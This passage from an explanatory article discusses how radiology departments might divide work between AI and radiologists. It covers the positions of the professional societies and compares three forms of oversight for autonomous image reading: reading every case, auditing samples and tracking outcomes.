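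The American College of Radiology believes that patients are wary of overly automated care and more receptive when a qualified physician manages the AI. This belief reflects the impressions of people who work with patients and have an interest in the conclusion. Radiologists also tend to be reluctant to let AI read images alone. Those interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* wanted AI to interpret mammograms only under human supervision.

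A more useful survey would describe the actual choice, such as an AI result today or a radiologist's result in two weeks, and include how many cancers each would miss. A screening programme could also let women ask for a human reading. If the offer were clear, the share who asked would show how many object strongly enough to act. Kotter and colleagues leave open whether patients should give separate consent to AI.

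### Dividing cases instead of sharing them

Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed a middle course in a July 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. They argue that neither shared reading nor complete automation is the best arrangement, and that AI and radiologists should have separate jobs. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes their three models:

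- AI first: the AI prepares the case, for example by summarizing the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
- Doctor first: the radiologist interprets the image, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- Case allocation: the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two work together on the rest.

A hospital could switch between these approaches, having the AI go first on chest radiographs at night and the doctor go first when teaching trainees, which would partly answer the worry about training. Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that Rajpurkar and Topol favour case allocation. Case allocation includes letting AI clear normal studies on its own and the MASAI design, in which the AI's score determines how many radiologists read a mammogram.

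Rajpurkar helped run the chest radiograph experiment, and the proposal responds to its results. If either the AI or a radiologist decides a case alone, nobody has to weigh two opinions. In a 2026 lecture, summarized in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, he specified that the AI would read the cases where its confidence is high and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure.

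*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a 2026 review, suggests that separate roles may let people and AI make up for each other's mistakes, because their errors only partly overlap. That can happen when both examine the same image. Under case allocation, however, most images get one reader, so no radiologist has a chance to catch a cancer that the AI confidently clears. The benefit of case allocation comes from sending each case to whichever reader is better at it, and it depends on the AI's confidence being justified.

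The AI-first model does not fully separate the AI's work from the radiologist's either. If the AI's summary of a patient's records leaves out a symptom or stresses the wrong one, that error will influence how the radiologist reads the image. Rajpurkar and Topol accept that these systems must get much better at handling context before hospitals use them widely. They call for pilot programmes with openly published results and for a clinical certification scheme beyond the FDA's safety review, perhaps run by independent bodies.

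### Where the professional bodies stand

None of the main radiology bodies currently endorses leaving images unread by radiologists, but several have not ruled it out for the future. In January 2024, five societies from Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand published a joint statement that included ways to assess whether an AI is suitable for autonomous use, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Global societies issue statement on use of radiology AI*.

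| Body | Position |
|---|---|
| European Society of Radiology, 2025 | People trained for the task should oversee AI, and products that affect patients' health need large studies at several centres. It takes no explicit position on unread images. |
| Royal College of Radiologists, 2026 | Autonomous AI is "not currently permissible or well-evidenced", but could play a greater role in time. More autonomy should require stronger evidence. |
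| American College of Radiology, 2025 | Autonomous AI should operate only under the oversight of licensed, qualified clinicians. |

The American College of Radiology (ACR) has softened its position on autonomous AI. Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that in 2020 the ACR and the Radiological Society of North America asked the FDA not to develop a regulatory pathway for such products yet, including those that identify normal examinations. In its *ACR Response to OSTP RFI on AI Regulatory Reforms* (2025), the college instead set a condition for their use. Its 2026 letter defines a qualified user as someone who could do the same work without the AI, which would rule out most family doctors as supervisors of a system that clears radiographs.

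The European Society of Breast Imaging is stricter than the wider European society, since Schiaffino and colleagues treat AI only as an optional aid. The Australian and New Zealand college (RANZCR) calls for keeping a "human in the loop" in its *Autonomous AI Position Paper* (2024). Jha accepts that phrase but says it need not mean a human for every radiograph.

### Three forms of oversight

Much of the disagreement comes from using "oversight" for three different activities.

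| Form | Who benefits | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading every case | The patient in the image | AI mistakes that a radiologist can see | It costs the most, and attention may fade |
| Auditing a sample | Mostly later patients | How often the AI misses what radiologists would catch | It can overlook rare or brief faults |
| Watching outcomes | Later patients | Disease that both the AI and radiologists missed | Results can take years |

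Radiologists can correct an AI's mistakes before every patient gets a result only if they check every scan. Auditing a sample takes much less time. If two radiologists each spent 25 seconds on 3,000 of the 60,000 cleared mammograms in the earlier example, they would need about 42 hours in total, compared with 830 for all of them. But the audit would not directly protect the other 57,000 women.

Jha's comparison with blood counts is a better argument for audits than for doing without oversight, because laboratories regularly test their machines on control samples with known values. A hospital could similarly run a fixed set of old images through its AI every morning to detect a faulty software update. Someone would still have to read new images to detect a change in the hospital's X-ray machine, since that change wouldn't affect the stored images.

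Existing systems for monitoring AI often rely on radiologists' readings. The American College of Radiology's registry, Assess-AI, compares AI results with radiologists' reports, so it cannot check the AI's result on a study that no radiologist has read. To make these comparisons, a hospital that adopted autonomous reporting would have to pay radiologists to report some of the studies. Gleeson says that developers have not monitored their own products well after sale, and the Royal College of Radiologists wants a single national system through which clinicians can report errors.

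Of the three, only tracking outcomes can reveal disease that nobody saw, but it takes years and large datasets. Kotter and colleagues argue that radiology departments cannot do this work alone.

Hospitals can also combine these forms with a quick human check that is less thorough than a full reading. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a system that clears some prostate MRI scans. Staff can override it and send a scan to a radiologist if the image is poor or does not seem to match the result. Radiographers already check the quality of each image they take, so a hospital could let them do the same for chest radiographs and mammograms at little extra cost. They would catch some obvious mistakes, such as a large tumour reported as normal, but probably few of the subtle ones that make up most of the AI's known misses.
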